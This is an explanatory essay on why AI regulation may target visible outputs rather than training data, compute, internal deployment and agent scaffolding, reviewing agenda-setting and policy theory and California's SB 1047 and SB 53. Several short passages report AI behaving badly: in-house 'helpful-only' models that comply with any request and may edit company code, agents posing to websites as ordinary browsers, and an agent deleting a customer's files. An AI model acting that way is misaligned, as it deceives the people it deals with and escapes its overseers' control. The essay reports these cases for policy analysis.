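# Why AI regulation may favour visible outputs over hidden layers

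## The layers of an AI system and who can see them

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It has grown quickly. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Some AI laws govern a system's output, meaning what the system shows or does to people outside the company. Output can be text, images, speech or an action such as placing an order. Other laws govern the data, machinery and in-house work behind the output.

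Most people meet AI only through its outputs. One hypothesis about AI law holds that public attention therefore steers lawmakers towards outputs and away from four hidden layers that outsiders do not normally see: training data, computing power, AI that a company uses in-house, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. (Engineers also use "hidden layer" in a different sense, for a part of a neural network.) The hypothesis draws on agenda-setting theory, the study of how some problems and not others come before lawmakers, and on salience, which is how much attention the public and the news give an issue compared with other issues.

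### One product, from data to output

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI, involves all of these layers because it answers questions and can carry out tasks on websites.

Training data are the text, images and other examples a model learns from. Developers collect huge numbers of examples from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material before training starts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They also license material from publishers, pay people to write new examples and generate artificial ones. OpenAI discloses very little about the data it uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. OpenAI, judged on its model o3, met 8% of the points on how it acquired its data and none of those on the data's properties, such as size and languages.

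Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering questions also takes compute, and "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, need more of it for each answer.

Training produces a model, a very large set of numbers (weights) that determine how the system turns an input into a response. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Outsiders can test a model through the product, and they can download the weights if the company releases them. The model is partly visible, between the hidden layers and the output, because outsiders can test it even when its maker publishes nothing about its size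 or design.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. The in-house version can differ considerably from the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these versions edit company code or launch training runs. They describe this internal use as upstream of public products because companies use their best systems to help build the next ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

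Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions and running it in repeated steps. ChatGPT's agent works in a virtual computer with its own browser and asks the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. With other settings, the same model could pay without asking. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and argue that much safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools and memory as well as the model's abilities. Responsibility for scaffolding is often split. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its agent, whereas the business-software company HubSpot provides a platform where customers configure their own agents using OpenAI's models. These customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use their agents in settings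 HubSpot did not foresee.

The chain ends with an output and what someone does with it. An output is separate from its use, since the same fabricated video of a senator may serve as satire or as fraud. California's AI Transparency Act regulates outputs by making developers of generative AI enable digital watermarks. An Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring is use-based regulation, since it applies to what an employer does with a system, regardless of the underlying model.

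### Who can see what

The table sets out what each group can observe without the company's help, and, for regulators, what the law may add.

| Layer | Users | Journalists and outside researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | Web crawlers visiting sites; little else | Little, unless a law compels disclosure |
| Compute | Nothing in the product | Sites, power and probable chips; seldom who uses them | Building and pollution permits; not the training runs |
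| Trained model | Its answers | Its behaviour in tests; weights, if released | The same, plus reports that some laws require |
| Internal deployment | Nothing | Almost nothing | Confidential summaries under some laws |
| Scaffolding | Some of the agent's steps | Behaviour in tests; code, if published | Little more than the public |
| Output | Their own, in full | Whatever users share, and their own tests | The same, plus some incident reports |
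| Use | Their own | Single cases; rarely the overall pattern | Much the same |

Companies also voluntarily disclose more about the visible layers than the hidden ones. In the index by Wan and colleagues, the average company scored 9.2 out of 34 points on the resources that go into a model and 17.8 out of 36 on its distribution and use. Averages were 15% for the properties of training data, 26% for compute and 69% for acceptable-use policies, the rules that tell customers what they may do. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, which shows that companies can disclose more if they want to. But in 2025 only 30% of the companies that the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

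Outsiders can sometimes learn about a layer that a company does not disclose, and compute is the clearest example. According to *Methodology*, which describes how the research group Epoch AI tracks data centres, its staff identify the buildings in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They count cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat a site can shed, and use this to estimate how much power the computers draw and how many chips that power could supply. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, estimates from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a margin of error from 30% to 79%. The images do not show who rents the chips or how many they rent, and companies often keep those arrangements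 secret. The images also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions.

Scaffolding is harder to study from outside. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were entirely closed at the product level. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. Users see a little more, since ten of the agents display a detailed trace of their actions.

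Even outputs and uses are less visible than they seem. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, and six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop may fill an order without knowing that an agent placed it. Uses are even harder to see. Anyone can look at a faked picture, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software sorted the applications. Companies in the transparency index scored on average only 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact, so although the public can read what customers are allowed to do with a model, it can learn little about what they actually do.

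Regulators see some information that the public does not. Voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from in-house use. Kwon and Casper say that officials do not get the underlying test data and cannot independently verify the summaries. Regulators have no such advantage over the public for scaffolding. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators.

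### Breakdown and notice

Sociologists described a similar blindness in older technologies. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system meant to connect some 1,400 biologists who worked on a worm, and listed the features that make something infrastructure. It supports a task without drawing notice and becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down, a bridge washes out or the power fails. They added that what counts as infrastructure depends on who is looking, since the water supply that is background for a cook is a plumber's job. Star later wrote in *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* that much of it is also "mundane to the point of boredom".

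The hidden layers of AI fit this description well. Scaffolding is in the background for a person who asks an agent to book a table, but maintaining it is an engineer's job. If Star was right, the public should notice these layers mainly when something fails.

*Now You See It* (2021), an article on users and maintainers, sets out the limits of the idea that breakdown exposes infrastructure. It distinguishes function that comes from a technology's design from function that people sustain through constant maintenance and repair. AI adds another difficulty, because the public can see a chatbot's dangerous answer but cannot tell from the answer alone whether the cause lies in the training data, later training or the scaffolding. A legislature that responds to the failure may therefore regulate such answers without addressing their cause. A failure inside an AI company may produce no public sign.

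The public notices compute for a different reason, which is that data centres occupy land and use electricity even when the AI works perfectly. Wan and colleagues link the boom in data centre construction to higher energy prices. People who object to data centres for these reasons may bring about rules on compute that have nothing to do with model safety.

### Predictions and rival explanations

The hypothesis leads to three predictions, and the history of AI law could contradict each of them.

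If the hypothesis is right, laws should mostly target outputs. Comparable numbers of laws on training data, compute, internal deployment and scaffolding would count strongly against it. The survey by Curl and Rozenshtein gives some early support. More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-made campaign material, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. The support is weak because Curl and Rozenshtein set out to cover harms from using AI and left aside copyright and the environmental harm of building it, so their selection leans towards outputs and uses.

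If AI regulation favours visible outputs, we would expect legislatures to act soon after a widely reported harm and to neglect similarly serious harms that the news doesn't cover. Lawmaking that kept pace with technical advances, or with the number of people harmed, would be evidence against this hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, rules on hidden layers will come late, be weak, or serve a purpose other than safety, such as copyright, trade or electricity prices. This prediction is the easiest to satisfy because any of these outcomes would count, so the most important cases are possible exceptions. A binding safety rule on a hidden layer, adopted promptly and without a prior scandal, would be good evidence against the hypothesis.

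Other explanations could account for much the same pattern of laws without public attention. Perhaps lawmakers regulate outputs because harm occurs there. A sexual deepfake injures its victim through its circulation rather than through the chips used to produce it. If so, laws should track the amount of harm whether or not newspapers report it, and lawmakers should readily regulate a hidden layer when harm arises there. Harm sometimes arises in the data layer, which the public rarely sees. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI scraped billions of images from platforms such as Facebook to build its database, and a privacy lawsuit over the practice ended in a $50 million settlement.

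Output rules may also be easier to enforce. An official can look at an unlabelled video, but needs the company's cooperation to check a training set. Curl and Rozenshtein add that interventions further upstream are blunter, and that lawmakers have reason to place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If ease of enforcement determines what gets regulated, compute should be the first hidden layer to be regulated, because data centres are large, fixed and visible from orbit. Legislatures should also tend to avoid output rules that are hard to apply. But states have passed many laws on election deepfakes, which fits poorly with that second prediction because "misleading" is very hard to define. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on free-speech grounds.

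A third possibility is that companies resist rules on hidden layers harder than rules on visible outputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies conceal their compute because they see it as a competitive advantage, and their training data because of copyright lawsuits. The same motives would lead them to oppose laws that forced disclosure. In that case, lawmakers would have proposed rules on hidden layers that companies then defeated or weakened, so failed bills should be as informative as enacted ones. If inattention is the cause, few such bills should exist.

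Public attention and ease of enforcement are the hardest two explanations to separate, because both depend on visibility. Kwon and Casper observe that frontier AI rules concentrate on external deployment, where systems are more visible, which fits either explanation. But attention depends on what the public can see, while enforcement depends on what officials can see. Neither explanation easily accounts for why California and New York covered internal deployment in their laws, since hardly anyone outside the companies, including officials, could observe it.

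## How a problem gets lawmakers' attention

Public attention can steer AI law towards outputs only if news coverage influences what the public pays attention to, and the public's attention in turn influences what legislators take up. Political scientists have studied this process since the early 1970s, mostly on subjects far from AI, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

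### From the news to public priorities

During the 1968 US presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how prominently local and national news covered each issue. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported that the voters' ranking of issues by importance was almost identical to the ranking by news prominence, with a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The finding is about which issues people consider important, not what they want done about them.

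Later studies found weaker but still substantial links. McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.5 or better. One, covering the 1960s, found a correlation of 0.78 between news magazine coverage and the public's answers in Gallup polls about the most important problem facing the country. A correlation alone does not show whether coverage shapes public concern or follows it, since editors also print what already worries their readers. Studies that follow opinion over time are better for distinguishing the two, and one with nine rounds of interviews during the 1976 election year also found that the news strongly affected the public.

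*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the research then moved from issues to the attributes of issues. Coverage can make one aspect of a subject prominent and leave another in the background. This matters more for AI than the original finding about issues, because AI can lead the news while nearly every story is about something a chatbot wrote.

Public attention also fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public takes little notice. In the second stage, a dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem, and people expect the government to solve it quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Cars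 cause smog, for instance, but drivers value the mobility cars give them. In the fourth stage, interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or uncomfortable, and a newer issue takes over. In the post-problem stage, attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

Downs added that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. He also thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These typically hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, so interest falls once the dramatic pictures stop. On this account, the hidden layers of AI are in the pre-problem stage, because specialists worry about them but no event has made the public worry too.

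The organisations that lawmakers create during a surge of concern tend to outlast it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency from the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s that was still running programmes after poverty had stopped making headlines. If a surge of concern about AI focuses on outputs, the offices and legal duties that survive it will probably focus on outputs too.

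Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in official records. They identified 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67% of the changes fell in the 1970s (which in their data runs to mid-1982).

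They then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government reorganisation peaked in the same decade, and in four more, reorganisation peaked in the next decade. Reorganisation peaked before public concern only in social welfare. The creation of entirely new organisations matched public concern less closely, peaking before it in three of the twelve areas.

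This is only rough support for the idea that governments respond to public concern, because two peaks in the same decade could have come in either order. The measure also misses policy changes made without reorganisation. Peters and Hogwood mention the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment with no significant change in its structure.

Their records also suggest that the first few years of AI law may be a poor guide to what follows. After a burst of new organisations, governments spent years replacing and adjusting them. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Legislators who start with rules on outputs may therefore return later to regulate parts further inside the system.

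### Problem, solution and political moment

Public concern leads to a law only if somebody has one to propose. John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and described policymaking as three largely separate streams. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes. The second is proposals, which specialists develop and revise for years, often before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when the streams meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the advocates he called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is drawing attention.

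Kingdon's model suggests another reason why legislatures might regulate outputs first. A rule requiring labels on AI-made images is easy to draft and resembles labelling rules for other products. A rule on the permissions a company gives its AI agents has fewer precedents. When a policy window opens, the labelling bill may be the only one ready, even if lawmakers know that other layers exist. Kingdon also found the news media less influential than he had expected, because they tended to report what was already under way in government.

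Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines one way a policy window opens, through focusing events. These are sudden, harmful and widely reported, and they draw the attention of the public and lawmakers at the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The timing matters because officials and established interest groups normally learn of a problem before the public does, and can define it or play it down. After an oil spill they have no such head start, and groups that want change can point to something everyone has just seen.

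A disaster does not always lead to reform. Birkland found that an organised community of scientists and engineers could turn each new earthquake into proposals, while there was little such organisation around hurricanes. What an event looks like also affects the argument that follows. An oil spill leaves dead birds on a beach. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 left far less to photograph, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power could argue over whether it proved the danger of reactors or the value of their safety systems.

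A widely shared fake video easily meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because voters and legislators can watch it on the same day. A failure in a model that a company uses only in-house usually would not, even if it did as much harm, because the company would learn of it first and could investigate, describe or conceal it before anyone else knew.

### Thresholds and sudden change

Lawmakers can deal with only a few problems at a time. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that this limit is the main constraint on government, rather than a lack of information. Agencies, researchers, companies and campaigners give policymakers more information than they can sort through. Policymakers ignore some of it and give other parts far more weight than they deserve. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to the limits of human thinking and expect it in every complex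 institution.

They were challenging an older theory, incrementalism, which held that policy changes in small steps. Scholars had applied it with particular success to public budgets (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005). On this account, each programme starts from what it received last year, and programmes share any increase roughly equally. The theory tacitly assumed that officials respond to new information in proportion to its importance.

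Jones and Baumgartner propose a model of disproportionate response. Lawmakers do not respond to signals below a threshold, because they are occupied with other matters and changing a law takes effort. Meanwhile, the problem continues or grows, so when a signal passes the threshold, policy has to catch up all at once. Policy therefore changes rarely but sharply, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium.

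An example with invented numbers shows how a threshold can favour one problem over another. Suppose a legislature responds only to a problem that visibly causes at least 20 units of harm in a month. Problem A causes 60 units in one month and nothing in the other eleven. Problem B causes 10 units every month. Problem C causes the same harm as A, but outsiders can see only a quarter of it.

| Problem | Harm over the year | Most harm visible in any month | Does the legislature respond? |
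|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden and visible | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| B: steady and visible | 120 | 10 | No |
| C: sudden and mostly hidden | 60 | 15 | No |

Problem B does twice as much harm as A over the year but never reaches the agenda because its harm is spread too evenly. Nobody has concealed B, and no lobbyist has opposed action on it. C is as sudden as A, but it also stays off the agenda because too little of its harm is visible. A hidden layer of AI could resemble B, C or both.

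The result depends on counting month by month. A legislature that added up harm over the year and acted at 100 units would respond to B and ignore A. Regular statistics add up harm in this way. Annual counts of road deaths, for example, combine accidents that individually make only local news. AI has few such statistics. Wan and colleagues gave companies low scores for disclosing usage and impact, which suggests that outsiders could not easily compile them.

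The same example shows why a late response tends to be large. Suppose B starts at 10 units a month and grows by one unit each month. It reaches the threshold in the eleventh month, after causing 165 units of harm in total. By then, a legislature that responded in proportion would have adjusted its rules ten times, while this one writes its first rules for a problem that has doubled in size.

Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes the forces on each side of the threshold. Most of the time, negative feedback keeps policy stable. When one interest gains ground, its rivals mobilise and push back. Occasionally positive feedback takes over, and each change makes the next more likely. For example, politicians talk about an issue because the public seems concerned, and the public grows more concerned because politicians are talking about it. The book's examples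 include the creation of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in 1965, and the tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. The tobacco case began with the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, which others copied. State governments have passed most American AI laws, so a rule on a hidden layer could realistically spread from state to state in the same way, without Congress first supporting it.

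Public budgets provide the main statistical evidence for sudden change. Researchers calculate the yearly percentage change in spending on each budget category and plot how often changes of each size occur. Baumgartner (2012) calls the resulting graph the most general demonstration of the theory's power. Breunig (2006) explains that the changes should form a bell curve if governments respond to events in proportion, with some random error. If governments instead mostly ignore problems and occasionally overreact, the graph should have a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes and fat tails of very large ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve has.

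Researchers summarise the shape of the distribution with kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. For example, if 98 of 100 budget lines stay the same, one rises by 50% and one falls by 50%, the kurtosis is 50.

Changes in real budgets have the tall peak and the fat tails. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) found that budgets in many Western democracies mostly change very little but occasionally jump. It also identified the curve as a power function, in which very large changes are much more common than under a bell curve. That claim is less secure, and Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the graphs researchers commonly use to identify power laws can mislead. Researchers also disagree about the best way to measure the fat tails,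 according to Workman and Thomas (2024). Neither dispute removes the basic finding that most budget changes are small and a few are very large.

The cause of the jumps is harder to establish. If events such as wars come as sudden shocks, even a government that responded in perfect proportion would have a jumpy budget. Jones and Baumgartner answer that their argument does not require a smooth flow of information. This answer has some mathematical support, because the average of many independent signals tends towards a bell curve even when the individual signals do not follow one. It is weaker when one event, such as a world war, outweighs all the others.

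Slow institutions could also produce the jumps, even if attention were not limited. A statute needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature, whereas a committee can hold a hearing with far less agreement. Lawmakers who were fully aware of a problem could still fail to act on it for years. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* proposes that the public's priorities should show up more clearly where decisions are easier to make, and compares Gallup poll answers with several kinds of government activity. In AI policy, many hearings on training data or compute followed by few statutes would point to institutional friction or opposition rather than inattention.

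Jones and Baumgartner assume that governments have more information than they can attend to, but governments often lack information about hidden layers such as internal deployment and scaffolding. Greater public interest would not by itself supply this information, though it might lead to a law requiring disclosure.

### How a belief gains force through repetition

People can amplify a signal, although a threshold model treats its strength as given. Kuran and Sunstein explain how in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible and makes dissent risky.

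The informational part of a cascade changes what people believe. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames appears to think that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but accepts the claim because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed it, but accepts it because two people already believe it. Douglas sees that three people believe it and agrees without further thought, and Entin concludes that his friends cannot all be wrong. Each of them behaves sensibly, since few people have the time or training to check such a claim, but the shared belief rests on whatever Ames knew. Because so little evidence supports it, a small piece of new information may overturn it.

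The reputational part changes what people are willing to say. Someone who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may stay silent, or join in the alarm, to avoid looking stupid or callous. Officials may do so in advance, to protect themselves in case the spill turns out to be serious. The two parts reinforce each other. A listener who hears only alarm does not know that some speakers had doubts, and takes their agreement as evidence that the spill is dangerous. As more people conform, the remaining sceptics hear from fewer people who share their doubts.

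Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and place them in government, the media, companies and charities as well as campaign groups. These entrepreneurs choose a striking case, supply it to journalists and link it to a disaster that people remember, for instance by warning of "another Three Mile Island". Companies that want limits on damages in lawsuits publicise the most extravagant awards. Most availability entrepreneurs probably believe their own claims, since the availability heuristic affects them as much as anyone.

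A rival explanation is that industry resistance keeps the hidden layers free of rules. Economic theories of regulation predict that the side with more money and votes will win, but Kuran and Sunstein argue that a weaker side can win if it picks the right case and the right moment, and that it will afterwards seem to have been strong all along. If they are right, a small group with a vivid case about a hidden layer could defeat a wealthy industry. Such a case is hard to find because a training run is harder to show people than a faked picture.

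Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can be useful, since campaigns often overcome public indifference to long-standing problems. They also say that a lack of coverage can hide a serious danger. Cars in the United States hit deer about 500,000 times in 1996, killing 100 people. News outlets rarely covered such accidents but gave a great deal of space to industrial waste, and Kuran and Sunstein attribute the public's much greater fear of waste dumps to that difference.

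Kuran and Sunstein's evidence is weaker than their reasoning. Their main cases, including the scares over chemical waste at Love Canal and over Alar, a chemical used on apples, are ones where they thought the public had overreacted, and scholars would seldom notice a cascade that died out early. Nobody can directly observe how many people privately doubted what they were saying. Media coverage also does not always change behaviour. Kuran and Sunstein point out that many gay men in the United States continued to have unprotected sex in the late 1980s, despite years of heavy reporting on AIDS. The idea of a cascade helps to explain how a belief can spread further than the evidence justifies, but it does not predict which beliefs will do so.

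### A test on American AI policy

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the public leads Congress on AI. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify which ones dealt with innovation and the economy, with ethics, or with international competition. He then counted them by week and estimated whether a rise in one group's attention went with a rise in another's.

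The table shows how much one group's output rose above its weekly average when another group's attention rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. An asterisk marks results that would arise less than 5% of the time by chance alone, the usual threshold.

| Subject | Public's effect on Congress | *New York Times*'s effect on Congress | Congress's effect on public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4%* | 13.1%* | 2.4%* |
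| Innovation | 20.2%* | 18.0%* | 1.7%* |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

Public attention to AI in general led congressional attention, while Congress had almost no effect on public attention. On ethics, which included topics such as bias, transparency, human rights and safety, Schiff found no statistically significant influence. The effects are small in absolute terms, as the 22.4% increase amounts to about one and a half extra posts a week from all of Congress.

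The result surprised Schiff because technology policy is usually left to experts. He notes that Barberá and colleagues (2019) examined 100 policy topics and did not find that the general public led Congress. The result on ethics is uncertain because only 413 of the congressional posts touched on ethics, which is few for three years of weekly data. The estimated effect was about two-thirds the size of the effect for innovation, and it may have missed significance because there was too little data. Schiff allows that the public could have had some influence. The finding for competition is firmer, since the estimated effect there was close to zero.

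The study can show that changes in one group's attention coincided with or came before changes in another's, but not that one caused the other. The figures in the table compare activity within the same week, so they cannot show whose attention changed first. Schiff therefore ran a second analysis that included all three groups together and looked at the effects of attention in the previous two weeks. The results were similar, with public attention accounting for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. That makes it less likely that Congress was leading the public, but an outside event could still have reached the public one week and Congress the next. Schiff's models leave out focusing events, which are central to Birkland's theory.

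People who use the hashtag #AI on Twitter are also not a cross-section of the public, and Schiff suspects that their interests explain why they wrote so much about innovation. A member of Congress can post with little effort and without committing to a bill. The study measures an early step towards legislation, when the public may have more influence than it does once lawmakers are negotiating the text.

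The years 2017 to 2019 may be a poor guide to what came later. All three fell within one presidency, and they ended almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people then had talked with a capable AI system or made a realistic fake image, so most knew the technology from the news or from products in which they barely noticed it. Direct experience may since have given the public more influence on ethical questions. Schiff raises other possibilities, including that industry has captured AI policy, and notes that discussions of AI now focus more prominently on safety. His data also cover only Congress, while the states have passed most of the legislation.

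Schiff's categories do not separate outputs from hidden layers, so complaints about a biased answer and about the data behind it would both count as ethics. A more direct test of the hypothesis would sort messages by layer, trace them through to bills and laws in Congress and state legislatures, and include the dates of major incidents.

In Schiff's data, the share of congressional AI posts that dealt with ethics rose over the three years from almost nothing to about half, while the share among the public rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. This is hard to explain with any theory in which the public leads. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the people posting about AI. On competition with China, where the public had no measurable influence, Schiff suggests lawmakers may have been listening to military and geopolitical experts.

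## Who decides when the public is not watching

Governments also make policy on subjects the public ignores, as Schiff's results on competition with China suggest. If the hidden layers of AI attract little attention, the people who already deal with them may write the rules, possibly in ways that don't suit everyone else.

### Salience and complexity

In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley argued that the politics of regulation varies with an issue's salience and its complexity, roughly how much specialist knowledge people need before they can argue about it. He described four common patterns, each with its own participants, criteria for choosing and "pathologies", or typical ways of going wrong. The last column of the table applies his scheme to AI.

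| Pattern | Salience | Complexity | Who has most influence | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing room | High | Low | Politicians, campaigners, journalists | Deepfakes and other outputs; data centre sites |
| Operating room | High | High | Politicians and experts | A well-publicised bill on catastrophic risks |
| Board room | Low | High | Companies and specialist officials | Training data, compute thresholds, internal deployment, scaffolding |
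| Street level | Low | Low | Junior officials applying routine rules | Permits for a data centre's backup generators |

Sexual deepfakes and faked campaign videos are well suited to legislative hearings, because victims can testify and legislators can see what is wrong without knowing any engineering. Internal deployment is much harder to debate in public, since hardly anyone outside the AI companies knows enough to join the discussion.

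Training data is also a technical subject, but AI companies face organised opponents in the dispute over copyright. Publishers have their own lawyers and lobbyists, so a decision the public ignores will not necessarily favour the AI industry.

The public pays attention to only some decisions about compute. Neighbours of a proposed data centre come to public meetings, where they can talk about noise and electricity bills without knowing anything about chips. Few of them would come to discuss how many operations should count as a compute threshold, or which chips companies may export.

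Debate about scaffolding can also split between the public and specialists. An agent that deletes a customer's files makes a simple news story, so the public could argue about the agent's behaviour while engineers argue about the permissions that allowed it.

Some evidence suggests that who has influence depends on the kind of issue. *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates* (2015) uses salience and complexity to study why some US states resisted four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the REAL ID Act on identity documents. The characteristics of citizens, elected officials and specialised interest groups all helped explain which states resisted, and the pattern varied with the type of policy. However, state resistance to federal law is quite different from the regulation of an industry.

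### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and undo compromises between workers and managers, yet the public rarely pays attention to the rules.

Culpepper compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Political parties and legislatures were largely uninvolved, and organised managers made the rules. He attributes the managers' influence to their superior lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and gives little weight to campaign donations. He also attributes the divergence between French and German institutions to managers. This strengthens his case because the rules followed managers' wishes even when those wishes differed between countries.

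He also looked at executive pay, which involves the same companies and managers but is an issue voters care about. He found that its politics were "noisy" and that managers had less control. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, quote his general conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Executive pay is both more salient and easier to understand than takeover law, so Culpepper's comparison leaves some doubt about whether managers lose influence because people are watching or because people understand the issue. Studying an issue that is both prominent and complex would help separate these two explanations.

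If Culpepper is right, public inattention and industry resistance are compatible explanations for weak rules on hidden layers, because inattention would allow the resistance to succeed. We would then expect companies to weaken bills through technical amendments that few people notice, and only occasionally to need an open fight.

Publicity weakens business less when companies have already persuaded the public. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) partly agrees with Culpepper, arguing that legislators respond more to their constituents when business presents a united front. But he also argues that companies influence legislation most when they work with think tanks and similar organisations to shape what Americans believe government should do.

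*Business Power in Noisy Politics* (2020), which examines a Swiss popular vote on energy policy, proposes that established companies can use their importance to the economy to influence voters directly. In an AI debate, a developer could warn that a rule would drive jobs and investment out of the state. Firms in a heated dispute may also avoid taking a position or hedge their bets, according to *Brexit and British Business Elites*.

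Salience can also change. Morgan and Ibsen conclude from four studies that it is socially constructed rather than a permanent feature of a policy area. Campaigners can draw public attention to a technical subject, and companies can try to make a prominent one seem technical. Culpepper later described the politics of populist parties as "high-volume, low-content", meaning noise that changes the conditions for business without much discussion of policy. A loud public argument about AI could likewise leave the details of a bill to the people already negotiating them.

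### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a complex bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It covered model training and cloud computing, and it attracted unusual publicity for a technical bill. Elon Musk supported it, OpenAI and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and film actors urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

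He then asked a group of experts, led by two academics and the president of a policy institute, to report on how to regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted some of their recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. The table draws on *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and on Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

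| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Same compute threshold; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Training | Safety protocols beforehand, including a way to shut the whole system down | No prescribed safeguards; large companies publish their own safety framework and must follow it |
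| Release | No release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | A public report on each new model |
| Cloud computing | Operators check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Changes to scope | A new state board could make them | A state department advises the legislature |
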